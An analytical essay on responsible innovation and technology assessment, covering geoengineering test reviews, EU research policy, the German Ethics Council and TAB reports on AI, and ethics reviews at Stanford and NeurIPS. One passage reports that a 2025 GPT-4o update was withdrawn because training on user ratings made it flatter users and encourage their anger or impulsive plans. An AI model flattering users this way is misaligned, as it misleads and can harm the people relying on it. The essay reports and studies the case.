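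Public opposition alone does not seem to explain the outcome. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues discussed the test with 32 members of the public in workshops. Almost all were willing to let it go ahead as research, though very few were fully comfortable with using the technique on the climate.

In the SPICE case, the criteria changed the verdict. A conventional safety review would have stopped after the first two criteria and approved the test. The panel held the test back because of what the hose was for, which supports van Lente and his co-authors' view that it is valuable to look beyond measurable harm.

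The panel came too late to consider whether anyone should fund the hose. Harvard scientists later repeated the mistake with SCoPEx, a planned experiment to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon. They set up an advisory committee only after several years of work on the idea. According to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee could not influence early choices that would have benefited from review. It looked like an afterthought to outsiders, and some accused it of existing to justify the project. In 2021 the committee advised the team not to carry out even a test flight without particles in Sweden until it had consulted people there. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

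Jinnah and Dove (2025) nevertheless argue in *Solar radiation management*, from the history of geoengineering between 2006 and 2024, that the field is less of an "ungoverned space" than people often say. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including a few small outdoor experiments. The agency requires consultation with local people and a published environmental assessment before any outdoor experiment can start. The SPICE panel asked for similar conditions, but this time the funder set them at the beginning.

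### Social researchers in the laboratory

Erik Fisher's studies are on a much smaller scale. They use midstream modulation, in which a visiting social researcher regularly asks scientists about decisions they are making. Fisher first tried it in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. From 2009 he led a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, in which ten doctoral students each studied a pair of laboratories. A typical visit lasted about 12 weeks. The visitor and the scientist discussed a decision under four headings (the opportunity, the considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes), and the visitor wrote down the answers to make later changes visible.

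Fisher and his colleagues reported changes in experimental set-ups and waste disposal. Daan Schuurbiers, who worked in one Dutch and one American laboratory, found that scientists also began to question the values behind their research. Steven Flipse and colleagues tried the method in industry, and afterwards all the participants saw reflecting on social and ethical questions as part of their job.

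These studies provide better evidence of cause than SPICE does, because they cover many small decisions and record the reasoning as it happened. If a chemist has used one solvent for a year and changes it the week after a visitor asks about alternatives, the question is the likely reason. But the laboratories had agreed to take part, nobody assigned the visits at random, and the visitors judged the results of their own work. Scientists may also tell a friendly ethicist what they think the ethicist wants to hear. Even a real change in the laboratory does not show that the eventual product was better for society, and finding that out would take many years.

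Fisher also studied funders, who make their choices before any laboratory visit. He and Genevieve Maricle examined how American and British decision-makers set priorities for nanotechnology, and found that social considerations played only a limited part. The field has produced more theory than evidence. Cuppen and colleagues sorted the literature up to early 2017 by type and found that the largest group of papers dealt with concepts, while fewer dealt with applying the methods.

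### Can competitors be responsible?

Most of these trials took place in universities, but companies develop most products. In a 2015 chapter, Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens argued that responsible innovation requires things that companies cannot provide. A company earns its return by knowing something that its competitors do not, so it has good reason to avoid the openness that mutual responsiveness requires. Investors bear the financial risk and expect to make the decisions. Because innovation is uncertain, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to steer it towards the right ones.

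An example with invented numbers shows how competition works against a conscientious company. Two companies can each launch a product at once or first spend six months and £1 million consulting the public. The market is worth £10 million. They share it equally if they launch together. Otherwise, the earlier one takes £8 million and the later one £2 million. The table gives the first company's profit in millions of pounds.

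| | Rival consults | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company consults | 4 | 1 |
| Company launches at once | 8 | 5 |

Each company makes more money by launching immediately, whatever its rival does, so neither consults. If consultation by both companies would cost £2 million and prevent £6 million of harm to the public, that harm still occurs.

This supports Blok and Lemmens on voluntary action. It also suggests a remedy, because a law requiring both companies to consult would cost each only £1 million and give neither an advantage. European chemicals law already works somewhat like this. Under its principle of "no data, no market", which von Schomberg cites, no manufacturer may sell a substance without supplying safety data. The law even requires companies to share the results of animal tests, which they can do without revealing how they make the product.

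The problem of foresight affects some of the four accounts more than others. It is serious for von Schomberg, who wants funders to choose research by its expected effects. Defenders of the four dimensions can reply that anticipation is not prediction, and that responsiveness is meant for cases where people guess wrong. This resembles Collingridge's advice, and it too works only while change is still practical.

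### Who can say no

In 2014, Michiel van Oudheusden argued that advocates of responsible innovation neglected its politics by describing deliberation as a matter of good procedure and overlooking two kinds of power. The first belongs to participants who are better than others at defining the problem and persuading the rest. The second belongs to people outside the discussion who decide to hold it and what to do with the result. He drew on a Flemish project that had brought nanotechnology researchers together with industry, public bodies and citizens.

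The objection applies most directly to mutual responsiveness. Even if a chemical company and the residents near its planned factory respond to one another, the company can still build elsewhere, while the residents have no comparable alternative. Von Schomberg wants civil society organisations to take a position on the whole innovation, not only on its risks, which makes them partly responsible for it. An organisation that thinks the product should not exist may reasonably refuse this role.

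Von Schomberg acknowledges part of the problem when he notes that the groups taking part may not represent the interests of those who are absent. He relies on public rules such as the precautionary principle to protect them. Genus and Stirling find that the literature generally makes little explicit provision for dealing with power, even where it calls for learning and adaptation.

A better reply is to give affected people a share in the decision. Owen and colleagues describe the Alzheimer's Society, a British charity where about 200 carers and people with dementia helped set research priorities and sat on the panels that selected grants. Unlike workshop participants, who depend on the organisers to pass on what they said, a carer on such a panel can vote against a project.

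### Codes of conduct and elected governments

Von Schomberg recommends codes of conduct when the risks are too uncertain to justify legislation. The European Commission issued one for nanotechnology research in 2008. He argues that a code lets governments act in time and allocate tasks to everyone involved, so that all share responsibility. Critics worry that such codes replace decisions by elected politicians with promises from the people those decisions should bind.

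Grunwald shares some of this worry. In Grunwald and Frigo, he describes how power shifted towards business under the free-market governments of the 1980s and 1990s. Democratic institutions lost influence, or seemed to, which left a "legitimacy vacuum" about who should determine the common good. He hypothesises that people expect responsible innovation to fill this gap. He would find that "deeply ambivalent", because scattered reflection on values can add to democratic decisions but cannot replace them.

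The criticism is less fair when applied to the parts of von Schomberg's proposal other than the codes. He treats compliance with fundamental rights as mandatory, and the precautionary principle is part of European law. A code can also be useful while legislators are still learning what they need to regulate. But if it stays in place once they know enough, the companies that follow it can argue that a law is unnecessary. An expiry date, like the one on Germany's trial rules for remote driving, would reduce this risk.

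### After Horizon 2020

The European Commission adopted the idea with mixed motives. It first presented responsible research and innovation in public in May 2011, at a workshop where officials asked experts to help define the term. One official, Octavi Quintana, said that civil society had to be involved early "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". In July 2012 a Commission official spoke at a session on whether responsible research could speed up Europe's economic renewal. Stevienna de Saille concluded that, under pressure from the eurozone crisis, the EU institutions came to treat responsible research and innovation as a route to immediate growth and discarded its moral meaning. Owen and his co-authors, who attended some of the early meetings, thought the motives were more varied. In their view, some officials wanted growth, some may have wanted to protect a research programme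 from budget cuts, and some seemed to believe in the idea.

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, made responsible research and innovation a theme throughout. A separate programme, Science with and for Society, had about €460 million for it, or roughly 0.6% of Horizon 2020's budget. To make the idea manageable, the Commission divided it into public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. Officials could check most of these separately, but none of them required a project to explain why its technology was worth developing. Von Schomberg himself had written in 2012 that open access was a precondition for good research and not specific to responsible innovation. In 2020 Peter Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* that the EU supported the idea in principle but had implemented it poorly.

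Its successor, Horizon Europe, began in 2021 without a separate programme for science and society, and responsible research and innovation was no longer an overall theme. The regulation that set up Horizon Europe still uses the phrase and calls for citizens to help design research agendas. Applicants still face ethics checks and rules on open science, and public bodies need a gender equality plan. The EU therefore kept the parts that officials can verify but dropped the framework meant to connect them. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion programme for 2028 to 2034, closely tied to a new fund for European competitiveness.

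National funders have kept more of it. UK Research and Innovation, which now includes EPSRC, has a standard section on ethics and responsible research and innovation in its application form. Applicants must describe the issues their work raises and how they will manage them.

Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten looked back on the European policy in 2021 and called it an unfinished journey. Grunwald was still defending responsible innovation in 2026, describing it as a recent member of the "big TA family". He sees a huge overlap between its concepts and methods and those of technology assessment (TA), but considers TA much broader because it also advises the politicians who make the rules. The European programme supports his view, since a change of priorities in Brussels was enough to remove responsible innovation as a common theme, while the parliamentary TA offices, which have their own clients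 and budgets, carried on.

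## Generative AI and human judgment

In the spring of 2023, two German advisory bodies published reports on artificial intelligence within about a month of each other, and Grunwald was involved with both. TAB, the parliamentary assessment office he heads, studied ChatGPT. The German Ethics Council, a panel of scholars from law, philosophy, theology, medicine and the natural sciences, wrote a treatise on the ethics of relations between people and machines, which the president of the Bundestag had requested in October 2020. According to Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023), Grunwald belonged to the working group that drafted the treatise.

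The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) begins with a view of what people are, whereas many guidelines on AI begin with abstract values such as fairness. In this view, people direct their own lives because they can act for reasons, which also makes them responsible for what they do. The Council counts behaviour as action only if it is purposive, intentional and controlled. It thinks software has no intentions of its own and therefore neither acts nor bears responsibility, however much it changes the world.

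The Council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to which affected people, before which authority, for what, and under which norm. Grunwald's 2011 scheme had four parts and mentioned neither the affected people nor the authority. It included the quality of the available knowledge, which the Council treats as a separate condition for holding anyone responsible. Adding the affected people and the authority is useful for AI, because a person harmed by a decision may not know whom to complain to.

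### Widening or narrowing authorship

The Council mainly asks whether people gain or lose authorship when they delegate a task to a machine. It distinguishes three effects: expansion, diminishment and replacement. Suppose a village doctor lets a program read her X-rays and uses the time to talk to patients. Her options have expanded. If five years later she can no longer read an X-ray herself, her options have diminished, although nobody planned this. If the clinic dismisses her and relies on the program, the clinic has deliberately replaced her.

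When the German Ethics Council (2023) launched its opinion on AI, it quoted its chair, Alena Buyx, as saying that AI "must not be used to replace people". The opinion itself is more permissive and accepts that software may take over particular tasks. In the Council's view, whether replacing people is wrong depends on how it affects others, especially those whose cases the software now decides.

This test has the advantage of not depending on whether machines can think. The Council argues at some length against functionalism, the theory that mental states consist entirely in the functions they perform, so that a computer could have them. But a functionalist can also use the test, by asking whether the village doctor and her patients have more options than before.

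This approach is less helpful when some people gain authorship and others lose it. The Council recognises that this happens and wants particular attention paid to vulnerable groups, but it gives no general rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. When standards of fairness conflict, it wants the matter settled by democratic procedures rather than by the software's developers.

### From clinics to benefit offices

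In medicine, the Council sees clear gains from delegating small and medium-sized tasks to AI. Doctors can detect tumours earlier and spend less time on routine work. If careful studies show that an AI application is better than conventional treatment, the Council says all patients concerned must have access to it. But it opposes replacing doctors completely, even where they are scarce, because patients in complex treatment need a person who is responsible for it.

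These two recommendations could conflict. Suppose a program made fewer errors alone than with a doctor, because the doctor sometimes overruled it wrongly. The Council could reply that the program should make the diagnosis alone while a doctor stays responsible for the treatment as a whole. This seems reasonable, but a human would no longer have the final say on the diagnosis.

Psychotherapy is already a difficult case. The Council notes that apps have sometimes replaced therapists, with few safeguards for quality or privacy. But apps may also reach people who would otherwise get help too late or not at all, and they don't replace a therapist for people who have none.

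The Council wants systems used in schools to be evaluated more strictly the more of the teaching they take over. It has few objections to a program that teaches one well-defined topic, or to a robot that lets an absent child take part in lessons. It rejects replacing teachers completely, because education is more than accumulating knowledge and pupils need other people to develop judgment.

The members thought the technology available in 2023 did not justify using software to measure pupils' attention from video and sound, but they disagreed about its future use. Some were open to it if it improved learning without unacceptable intrusion, while others wanted a ban. They had all accepted the same test, so the test alone did not settle the question.

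On social media, software mainly takes over the choice of what to read. This can save people time and help them find what they want, but it also pre-empts their judgment of what is relevant. The Council also reported that many political communications teams adapted their tone when Facebook began to favour posts that provoked strong reactions. It wanted platforms to offer content without personalised selection and to let users see opposing views. It also suggested considering a public European alternative to the commercial platforms.

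Public administration is a harder case because citizens often cannot go elsewhere. An algorithm can give a social worker better grounds for suspecting that a child is in danger, or correct a mistaken suspicion. But people tend to trust a machine's result more readily than a human judgment, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Software that officials use only for advice may gradually come to make the decisions. Critics say an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work puts a restrictive budget policy ahead of each person's needs.

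Grunwald's answer is that "humans continue to have the last word". The Council likewise wants every technical process to end with a person who can decide and must take responsibility. But leaving the final decision to a person may change little in a busy office. Suppose an official has eight hours for 80 applications and needs 20 minutes to check each of the software's recommendations properly. She can check 24 and has to accept the other 56 on trust. If she must also justify every departure from a recommendation, she has even less incentive to question it.

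The Council suggested examining whether to reverse this duty, so that officials would have to justify following the software. This is probably its most practical idea, but the office would need more staff or fewer cases, which would remove some of the savings that made the software attractive.

### Ten weeks to assess ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than four months before the Council published its opinion. On February 10, 2023, the Bundestag's research committee commissioned TAB to study the chatbot, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. By then, ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million monthly active users. TAB published the study ten weeks later, on April 21.

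Albrecht (2023) explains in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that he had no time for the outside expert reports that TAB normally commissions. He searched the literature, but little of it went beyond technical questions, so he used online media and social networks more than usual. He also attended events and held two online workshops, one with staff of Grunwald's institute in Karlsruhe and one with colleagues from other parliamentary offices. With few exceptions, he used only information available by March 24. He wanted to gather knowledge and critical questions quickly, and he put less weight than usual on policy options.

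According to the study, ChatGPT's underlying model first learned statistical patterns from about 300 billion pieces of text. People then supplied and rated answers, which the developers used to adjust the model for conversation. ChatGPT could summarise, translate and write program code, but it often stated falsehoods in fluent prose. Albrecht concluded that people could use such systems responsibly only where they could judge the results, or where factual accuracy mattered less. By this standard, a lawyer could use a chatbot to draft a contract, but a client with no legal training should not rely on a chatbot's draft.

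The committee discussed the study with experts at a public hearing on April 26, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). The study's success was one reason TAB later introduced a shorter format for urgent topics. This partly answers Grunwald's worry that assessment will always come too late for fast-moving technologies, because an office can work much faster if parliament accepts weaker evidence and fewer recommendations.

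Some of the study's expectations have held up well. Albrecht expected AI to automate at least part of the work with text and program code, and programmers now commonly review code that AI has written. He also expected more scientific publications written with the help of language models. Scientific publishers have prepared for this, and *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich et al., 2025) reports that several large ones require authors to disclose text from a language model, apart from routine editing.

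His expectation that use would become more expensive has proved less accurate. Developers have steeply cut the price of a given level of performance. The best models may still be expensive, but a user who needs only 2023-level performance can get it cheaply.

The account of what the models could not do has become outdated fastest. Albrecht reported that ChatGPT had rated ten kilograms of iron as heavier than ten kilograms of feathers, and cited critics who held that language models could not form abstractions. But in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

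False statements remain a problem. A critic in Albrecht's study blamed them on design decisions and thought that only new approaches to AI research could help. Albrecht also described developers' discussions of letting a model look things up while it answers. Chatbots now commonly do this and link to their sources, which makes claims easier to check, but the model may still misreport a source.

Albrecht had called the findings about strengths and limits provisional, so the study did not mislead careful readers. Still, the experience suggests that anyone writing a quick assessment should put a date on every limit they report and explain what should happen if the limit disappears.

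### What talk of "dominance" hides

In the 2026 interview with Frigo, Grunwald objects to a question about a world "dominated by AI". He says AI has neither a will nor intentions and "just calculates". If it seems dominant, that is because people have handed over their decisions to it and trust the results. He also thinks the phrase hides the companies that develop AI for their own purposes, such as opening up new markets. In his view, people who fear the machine forget those behind it, which helps powerful people avoid responsibility.

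Grunwald's claim that companies are responsible for their AI systems does not depend on his claim that the systems lack intentions. Even if a system did have intentions, the company that built and sold it would still have to answer for it, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does.

His use of "we" is less helpful, because blaming humanity in general hides who is responsible almost as much as blaming the machine does. He writes that "we humans" are guilty of failing to shape a humane world with AI. But a jobseeker whom software has classified as a poor prospect did not hand over any decision. The employment service did, using a supplier's software.

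A more serious objection is that harmful behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it agreed with users too readily and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans. The company said that it had begun to reward the model for good user ratings, and that this had probably weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check.

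Nobody at OpenAI intended this result, and it can be explained without assuming that the model has a will. An assessor who looked only at the intentions behind the model would have found nothing wrong. Assessors therefore have to examine what training produces as well as what developers want from it.

Grunwald had made much the same point five years earlier in acatech's *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021). He warned that AI systems can change unpredictably as they learn, and that risk assessments must consider the "learning of undesired effects". He wanted regular inspections, like those for cars in Germany. So he can accept the objection and still hold OpenAI responsible for its update. By his account of responsibility, other developers now have less excuse for the same mistake, because OpenAI's explanation has added to what is known.

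People can also lose control of a machine without deferring to it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself through the internet much faster than he had intended and made thousands of computers unusable. The program had no will, and its victims had not chosen to trust it. The danger exists even though Grunwald is right that "dominance" is a poor word for it.

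### Can AI do technology assessment?

Frigo also asked Grunwald whether AI could do technology assessment itself. Grunwald replied that ChatGPT could give a passable answer about the consequences of gene editing, but that this would only simulate an assessment. He gave four reasons:

1. AI can only extend patterns in data from the past, while people can think about the future without such data or even against them.
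2. AI does not include the people affected. It can only imitate their views.
3. AI judges relevance mainly by frequency, while assessors often look for weak signals.
4. Nobody can trace an AI system's results back to the data behind them, so nobody can properly check the quality of the assessment.

#### Thinking beyond past data

The first premise, in its strong form, is the hardest to defend. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs that they could not have found in their training data. Human mathematicians also build on earlier mathematics, so describing the models' work as "extending patterns" would not distinguish AI from people.

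The proofs are much weaker evidence about social foresight. A computer can check a finished proof step by step, but no program can check today whether care robots will weaken family ties in twenty years. Families may also respond to the prediction and make it false, whereas publishing a theorem does not change the axioms of mathematics.

Research on AI forecasting comes a little closer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark with questions about events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in the models' training data. The benchmark measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people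 with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

These results count against the idea that only people can anticipate events beyond their data. But such a benchmark supplies the questions, and most have a clear answer within months. With a new technology, the harder task is often to think of the question. In 1908 a good forecaster might have given a fair estimate of the number of cars in 1920, but nobody was asking about lead in petrol. The benchmark does not test whether AI would think of such a question, and human assessors have no proven record of doing so either.

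#### Including the people affected

The second premise is stronger. Jahnel and colleagues suggest that assessors could use a model to invent typical people and test how they might see a technology. But they cite studies in which model-generated opinions were more uniform than those of the real groups. An invented care-home resident may help an assessor notice a gap in a report, but she cannot object if the report misrepresents her, and her approval gives it no democratic legitimacy.

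Still, the premise applies to a chatbot that answers alone, not to everything AI can do. An AI agent could write to a hundred residents' families, ask follow-up questions and collect the replies, which would bring real views into the assessment. And if an assessment must always include the people affected, TAB's own ChatGPT study does not meet that requirement, because both of its workshops were for professional assessors, yet Grunwald would presumably still call it technology assessment.

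#### Weak signals

Language models learn from frequent patterns, but they can still report rare information. Suppose three out of 10,000 articles on a new battery mention that a solvent in it damages the liver. A program that lists the most common topics will probably leave this out, but one that an assessor has told to extract every reported health effect may well find it.

The premise therefore works better as a warning about careless use. Jahnel and her co-authors give a better reason for concern: assessors often study subjects so new that little or nothing has been published about them. If no article mentions the solvent, no instruction will help an AI find it in the literature. An assessor may still learn of it by phoning the factory, and so might an AI agent if someone thought to have it ask.

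#### Tracing the result

Grunwald's last premise is largely true of how models arrive at their answers. Even the reasoning a model writes out before it answers can omit things that influenced the answer. But people don't always need to know where a result came from to check it. For example, mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof without knowing how the AI found it.

People can check parts of an assessor's if/then chains by looking up the sources for each factual claim and examining whether the conclusion follows. But they cannot tell from the finished text what the author left out or why. A parliamentary committee can question a human assessor about omissions and hold her to her answer. An AI system can also produce an explanation, but it may not be the true one, and nobody can hold the system responsible for it.

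So Grunwald has good reasons not to accept a chatbot's answer as an assessment, which is the case he discusses. But his argument does not rule out an assessment in which AI does most of the research while people choose the question, involve those affected and take responsibility for the result. He seems to allow for this, since he welcomes AI as a tool and wants assessors to use it "to simulate possible futures". That use is hard to reconcile with his first premise unless he means that people must decide which futures to simulate and how to interpret them.

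### AI in the assessors' own offices

Jahnel and her co-authors work at TAB, Grunwald's institute in Karlsruhe (ITAS) and the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna (ITA). They list four uses for generative AI: producing text and images, searching the literature, analysing the content of documents, and generating ideas such as scenarios. In early 2025 these were still mostly possibilities. Assessors at ITAS and ITA were experimenting with the tools and planned to document the effects, but Jahnel and her co-authors found no reliable evidence yet on generative AI in policy advice.

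Generative AI may save less time than it appears to, because competent people have to check its output. If an assessor needs ten hours to summarise a set of papers, and an AI draft takes one hour to prepare and six to check, she saves three hours. If she has to read every paper in full to be sure the draft missed nothing, she may save none. Using AI to polish a text she has written herself carries less risk, since she already knows what it should say.

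Parliamentary offices have another reason to be careful with generative AI. TAB's value to the Bundestag depends on every party trusting its impartiality, and an unnoticed political slant in a model's wording could damage that trust. The parties review each report, but they would probably miss a slant they all share.

Existing rules for scientists cover only part of this. The German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina lets its authors use language models to improve wording and look for inconsistencies, but not to write passages from a prompt. The German Research Foundation forbids reviewers from entering confidential documents into such models. By October 2024, the technology assessment offices in Germany, Austria, Norway and the United States were working on their own guidelines and had agreed to cooperate. It was unclear who had the authority to issue common rules, since any rules for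 TAB, for example, would have to involve the Bundestag.

Even if the tools became accurate, Jahnel and her co-authors would still want assessors to consider the energy and water that AI uses, the low pay of workers who label training data, unresolved copyright questions, and Europe's dependence on American and Chinese companies. They also fear that assessors who rely on AI for analysis may lose the skill, which the Ethics Council called diminishment. For example, a young assessor who has never had to find the three important papers among a hundred may not notice when a program misses them.

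## Responsible innovation inside AI research

TAB could study ChatGPT only after OpenAI had released it. Some research programmes, universities and conferences have tried to act earlier by making AI researchers consider the social effects of their work while they plan it, or at least before they publish it. Erik Fisher's laboratory studies gave some evidence that this could change small decisions. The AI schemes are larger than his studies, and most are compulsory.

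The effects of these reviews are easy to overestimate. A researcher may say that a review made her think, promise to remove people's names from a dataset, and still publish the dataset with the names in it. A survey can record what she thought and promised, but somebody has to compare her work before and after the review to find out what she did.

### Ethicists in the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a European neuroscience and computing programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. More than 100 organisations took part, and the core budget was over €400 million, according to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. The project's scientists mapped and simulated the brain, and some developed robots and neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate nerve cells.

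Ethicists and social scientists were part of the Human Brain Project from the beginning. According to *Beyond Research Ethics*, they formed one of its 12 subprojects and worked on foresight, philosophy, public engagement and support for colleagues with ethical problems. A Foresight Lab at King's College London was responsible for anticipating the social effects of the project's science (Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, 2023, *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*). The Danish Board of Technology, known for its consensus conferences, helped consult citizens and led the ethics work in the final phase, according to its *Human Brain Project*.

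The ethicists also helped to write the project's standard operating procedures. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, project members could raise concerns through several channels, including an independent Ethics Advisory Board. Slides from ERCIM, a European network of computing institutes, show that in the last phase some ethicists had tasks within the scientific work, for instance on AI and on computer models of individual patients' brains.

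Rainey, Stahl and colleagues, in *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, call the idea behind this "meta-responsibility", which roughly means that somebody takes responsibility for making a project's many existing responsibilities fit together. Grunwald left open who should notice when each party relies on another to catch a danger, and meta-responsibility is a sensible answer. But the ethicists could mostly only advise, while the project's directors and the European Commission controlled the research plan and the money.

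The largest change in the project's direction came from a protest by neuroscientists. Its leaders had first concentrated on simulating the brain from the bottom up. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened a boycott. The project then reformed its leadership and turned towards building computing infrastructure for neuroscientists in general. It already had an ethics programme at the time, but the protesters had leverage that the ethicists lacked, because the project could hardly succeed without neuroscientists' cooperation.

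Evidence of the ethics programme's own influence is weak. The programme's members wrote many of the accounts of it, including *Beyond Research Ethics*, and nobody ran a similar project without ethicists for comparison. The programme produced procedures, training and public discussions, but it is not known how many experiments or designs they changed.

### A condition for funding at Stanford

American universities have review boards that must approve research on human subjects. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so a team that trains a surveillance system on existing data may never have to discuss the effects of surveillance with anyone.

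Stanford University began to fill this gap in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, when the review covered 41 proposals to an AI funding programme at the university. It worked as follows:

1. Applicants described the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and said how the design would reduce them.
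2. The funding programme judged the proposals on merit and passed on those it wanted to support.
3. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel either cleared the project or asked the applicants to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The programme released the money only when this was finished.

The panel could recommend against a grant, but the funding programme made the final decision. The panel asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond, and eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

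One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software that learned to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing them with diverse groups of students.

Another team made a weaker promise. The team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. Its members agreed to explain the importance of their privacy features in every paper they published. This might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

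In a survey after the review, 58% of the researchers who responded said it had influenced the design of their project. The respondents came from 23 of the 35 small projects. If the review influenced none of the other 12, the share across all 35 would be about 38%.

The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Bernstein and colleagues spoke to 16 researchers. Four could name a part of their research that they had changed, and one of these was considering making privacy the project's central question. Six expected some influence but were at too early a stage to name a change, and five saw none. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

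Four out of 16 is the better guide to whether designs changed, although nobody inspected the projects to confirm even those four. That would still be a good result for a one-page statement. Bernstein and colleagues note that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few had applied to the programme because of the review, so the results may not apply to less willing people. The panel's written comments, which raised new risks in 26 of the 35 small projects, are firmer evidence that it noticed things applicants had missed.

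#### The review since then

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The institute gave no new figures on changes to designs but described a case in which the review led to further work.

A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the review's instructions helped the researchers realise that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the researchers had proposed. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the review for help, which prompted its staff to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers took steps they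 would not otherwise have taken, whether or not the algorithm itself changed.

The review still operates. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page statement with each application. The review's recommendations are among the selection criteria. Winners must report on their findings and impact at the end, but the call does not require them to report whether they kept the promises in their statements. Adding that requirement would take almost no effort and would supply the most obviously missing evidence.

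Public funders have a similar opportunity. The US National Science Foundation already asks applicants about the "broader impacts" of their work. But Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) found in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. In 2024, the Stanford group urged the foundation to ask about harm as well. UK Research and Innovation already goes further, with the section on responsible innovation in its application form.

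### Impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, where reviewers choose among thousands of papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, positive and negative. Authors had usually finished their experiments by the time they wrote this statement.

The organisers gave the statements little weight in deciding which papers to accept. They told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*). They could reject a paper on ethical grounds after a separate review, but according to the programme chairs, only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to that review. The chairs rejected four of these and conditionally accepted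 seven.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. The average length was 169 words. About 10% of the papers in effect had no statement, which the rules permitted for theoretical work. The shortest statement was "Not applicable". Authors used synonyms of "positive" more often than synonyms of "negative", though counting words is a crude measure. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the great majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements. Some valued the chance to think, and 16% had asked for outside help.

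Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely. Authors mentioned efficiency in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19% and employment in only 6%. Some listed benefits and added a sentence about possible misuse at the end. Others said that their method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. That may be true of each paper, but small improvements can add up to a large advance, and if every author argued this way, none would have to discuss the field's direction.

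These analyses show how much effort authors put in and what they thought worth mentioning, but not whether anyone changed a design. The requirement may have led some authors to choose their next project differently, though nobody tracked their later work.

#### From statement to checklist

A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, announced in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They had consulted authors, who wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The checklist asks whether the paper discusses negative social impacts, and also covers matters such as reproducibility. NeurIPS (2021) gave further examples, including whether a dataset contains personal information or encodes bias against particular groups.

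Specific questions are easier to answer well than a request to describe the future of society, but the checklist also made it easier to say very little. In 2020 the impact statement did not count towards the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked. From 2021 the discussion of impacts did count. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with technical results.

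According to the conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026), the checklist is still compulsory but a separate section on impacts is not. The organisers can reject work that breaks their code of ethics, and they refuse research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describe the ethics review as a second round for papers that raise concerns in the technical review. In its call for this year's ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to read up to five papers, mainly within two weeks in July. Reviewers can notice missing consent forms in that time, but they can hardly assess how a new technique might affect the labour market.

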